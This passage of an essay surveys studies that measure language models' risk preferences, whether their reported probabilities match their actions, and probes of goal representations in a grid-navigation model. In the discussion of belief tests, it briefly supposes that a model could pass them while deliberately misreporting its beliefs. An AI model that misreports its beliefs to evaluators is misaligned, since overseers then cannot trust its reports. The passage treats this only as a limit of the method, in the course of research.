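Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models choices between investment portfolios. The prompt stated each portfolio's expected return, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures risk. The model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers read the probability of each letter directly for the seven models with public weights, and estimated it for most of the others by asking repeatedly.

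They then fitted a utility function of the form

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk averse, but by different amounts. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 40%. Qwen3-8B, with a β of 0.0031, values them at about 4.6 and 6.6, so it tends to take the second. Ministral 3 8B, with a β of 0.0114, values them at about 3.6 and −7.9, so it tends to take the first.

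Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices were consistent enough for a utility function. Here are three of their scores, each of which is 1 for a perfectly consistent model:

| Model | No circles | Identical options | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
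| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The first score shows that circular preferences were rare. The second score comes from offering the model a choice between two identical portfolios, labeled A and B. A score near 0 means the model almost always picked the same label.

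For the third score, the researchers added a portfolio that was worse than the other two and checked whether the odds between the original two changed. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of 3, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. This tests whether preferences depend on which other options are available, as the dinner guest's did, rather than testing von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, which matters most when two portfolios are almost equally good.

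These results look more consistent than those of Wang and colleagues, partly because Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and removed the effect of position before looking for circular preferences, while Wang and colleagues left it in. Portfolios are also easier to rank, since they differ in only two numbers. Neither result conflicts with the failure of Zhou and Ackerman's incentives, because a model can choose consistently when asked and still write no better when one of its top-ranked outcomes depends on its writing.

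The portfolio experiment assumes that the models accept the stated returns and risks, so it measures their attitudes to risk but not their beliefs. Buchanan and Foster also report that they could give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen attitude to risk by training it further. If the agent is the weights, this training either changed its preferences or replaced it with a new agent. If the agent is a character, the developers may have to check whether the training changed every character the model can play.

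### Comparing reported beliefs with actions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the probabilities that models report are the beliefs behind their choices, without assuming a particular utility function.

Suppose that on each of 100 mornings, a language model reports a 0.7 chance that the bridge is open. It sends the robot to the bridge on 50 of those mornings, and the bridge is open on 45 of them. It chooses the detour on the other 50, and the bridge is open on only 25. The reports are right on average, since the bridge is open on 70 mornings in all, but the model's choices contain information about the bridge that its reports leave out. If the reports expressed everything the model believed about the bridge, then among mornings with the same report, its choice would not help us predict whether the bridge was open.

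This reasoning works for any utilities that depend only on the action and the state. If utilities could also depend on the evidence the model had seen, a trivial utility function would explain every choice without attributing any beliefs to the model.

The researchers added a second condition, that as a model's reported probability of an event rises, the model should shift toward actions that are better if the event happens. They proved that if both conditions hold, the model's behavior matches that of some roughly rational agent with the reported beliefs.

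One study tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each model reported the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the patient or declined to.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted the patients' true conditions from the reported probabilities, then added the models' actions to the predictors. This reduced the average error by about 15% for Llama-4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the others. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and one, Llama-4 Scout on fever, violated even the weaker version.

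Passing both tests wouldn't show that a model had reported its real credences. A model that always reported the square of its credence could pass, because each report would still correspond to one credence and a higher credence would still produce a higher report. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

If a model reports its beliefs in one conversation and acts in another, it can't adjust its action to match its report. But this method assumes that the same agent is present in both conversations. If each conversation is its own agent, the test compares one agent's beliefs with another's actions, and a mismatch doesn't show that either agent is inconsistent.

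In earlier work, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. Yamin and colleagues point out that this work lacked a formal account of when bets and beliefs should match.

Beliefs can guide actions without obeying the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a 0.66 chance of a green lamp, a 0.95 chance of an open bridge if the lamp is green, and a 0.4 chance if it is red. Its probability for an open bridge should then be 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.4, or about 0.76, so the model is incoherent if it reports 0.7. Yamin and colleagues ran checks of this kind and found that the models were usually much less coherent than a simple statistical predictor. Models that did well at matching actions to beliefs didn't always do well on these checks.

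Andrews proposes measuring incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee for each unit staked. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to a bridge being open and 0.4 to it being closed. A bettor can sell the model half a share in each statement, where a full share pays 1 if the statement is true. The bettor receives 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55 and pays out 0.5 whatever happens, for a certain profit of 0.05. This check requires no information about the actual bridge, so a model with coherent but very inaccurate beliefs can pass.

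### Looking for a goal inside a model

If a model fails to reach a goal, it may not have been pursuing the goal, or it may have had an inaccurate picture of its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these cases by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model received a grid with walls, written as text, and a prompt instructing it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

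The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the path, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its behavior depended on both the goal in the prompt and a tendency in its weights to seek keys.

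The researchers then trained probes, small programs for extracting information from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The best probe correctly identified what was in a square about 70% of the time. It located the model's position and the goal only roughly, usually within two squares. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map was harder to extract, but another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

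Arghal and colleagues had a decoded map for each step, so they could score the model's moves against what it apparently believed, as we did for the courier robot with the out-of-date map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal on an open grid, so even a random move would often be optimal on the decoded map.

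The decoded map also fits the model's behavior less well overall than the real grid does. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one, so the model was probably using details that the probe missed. Arghal and colleagues got higher scores by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but if a move counts as optimal whenever it is optimal for any of them, adding positions can raise the score but never lower it.

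To test whether the model used the information the probes had read, the researchers replaced some of its internal numbers with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes read the map did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. These preliminary experiments leave open whether the decoded map is the belief that guides the model or a by-product of processing the grid.
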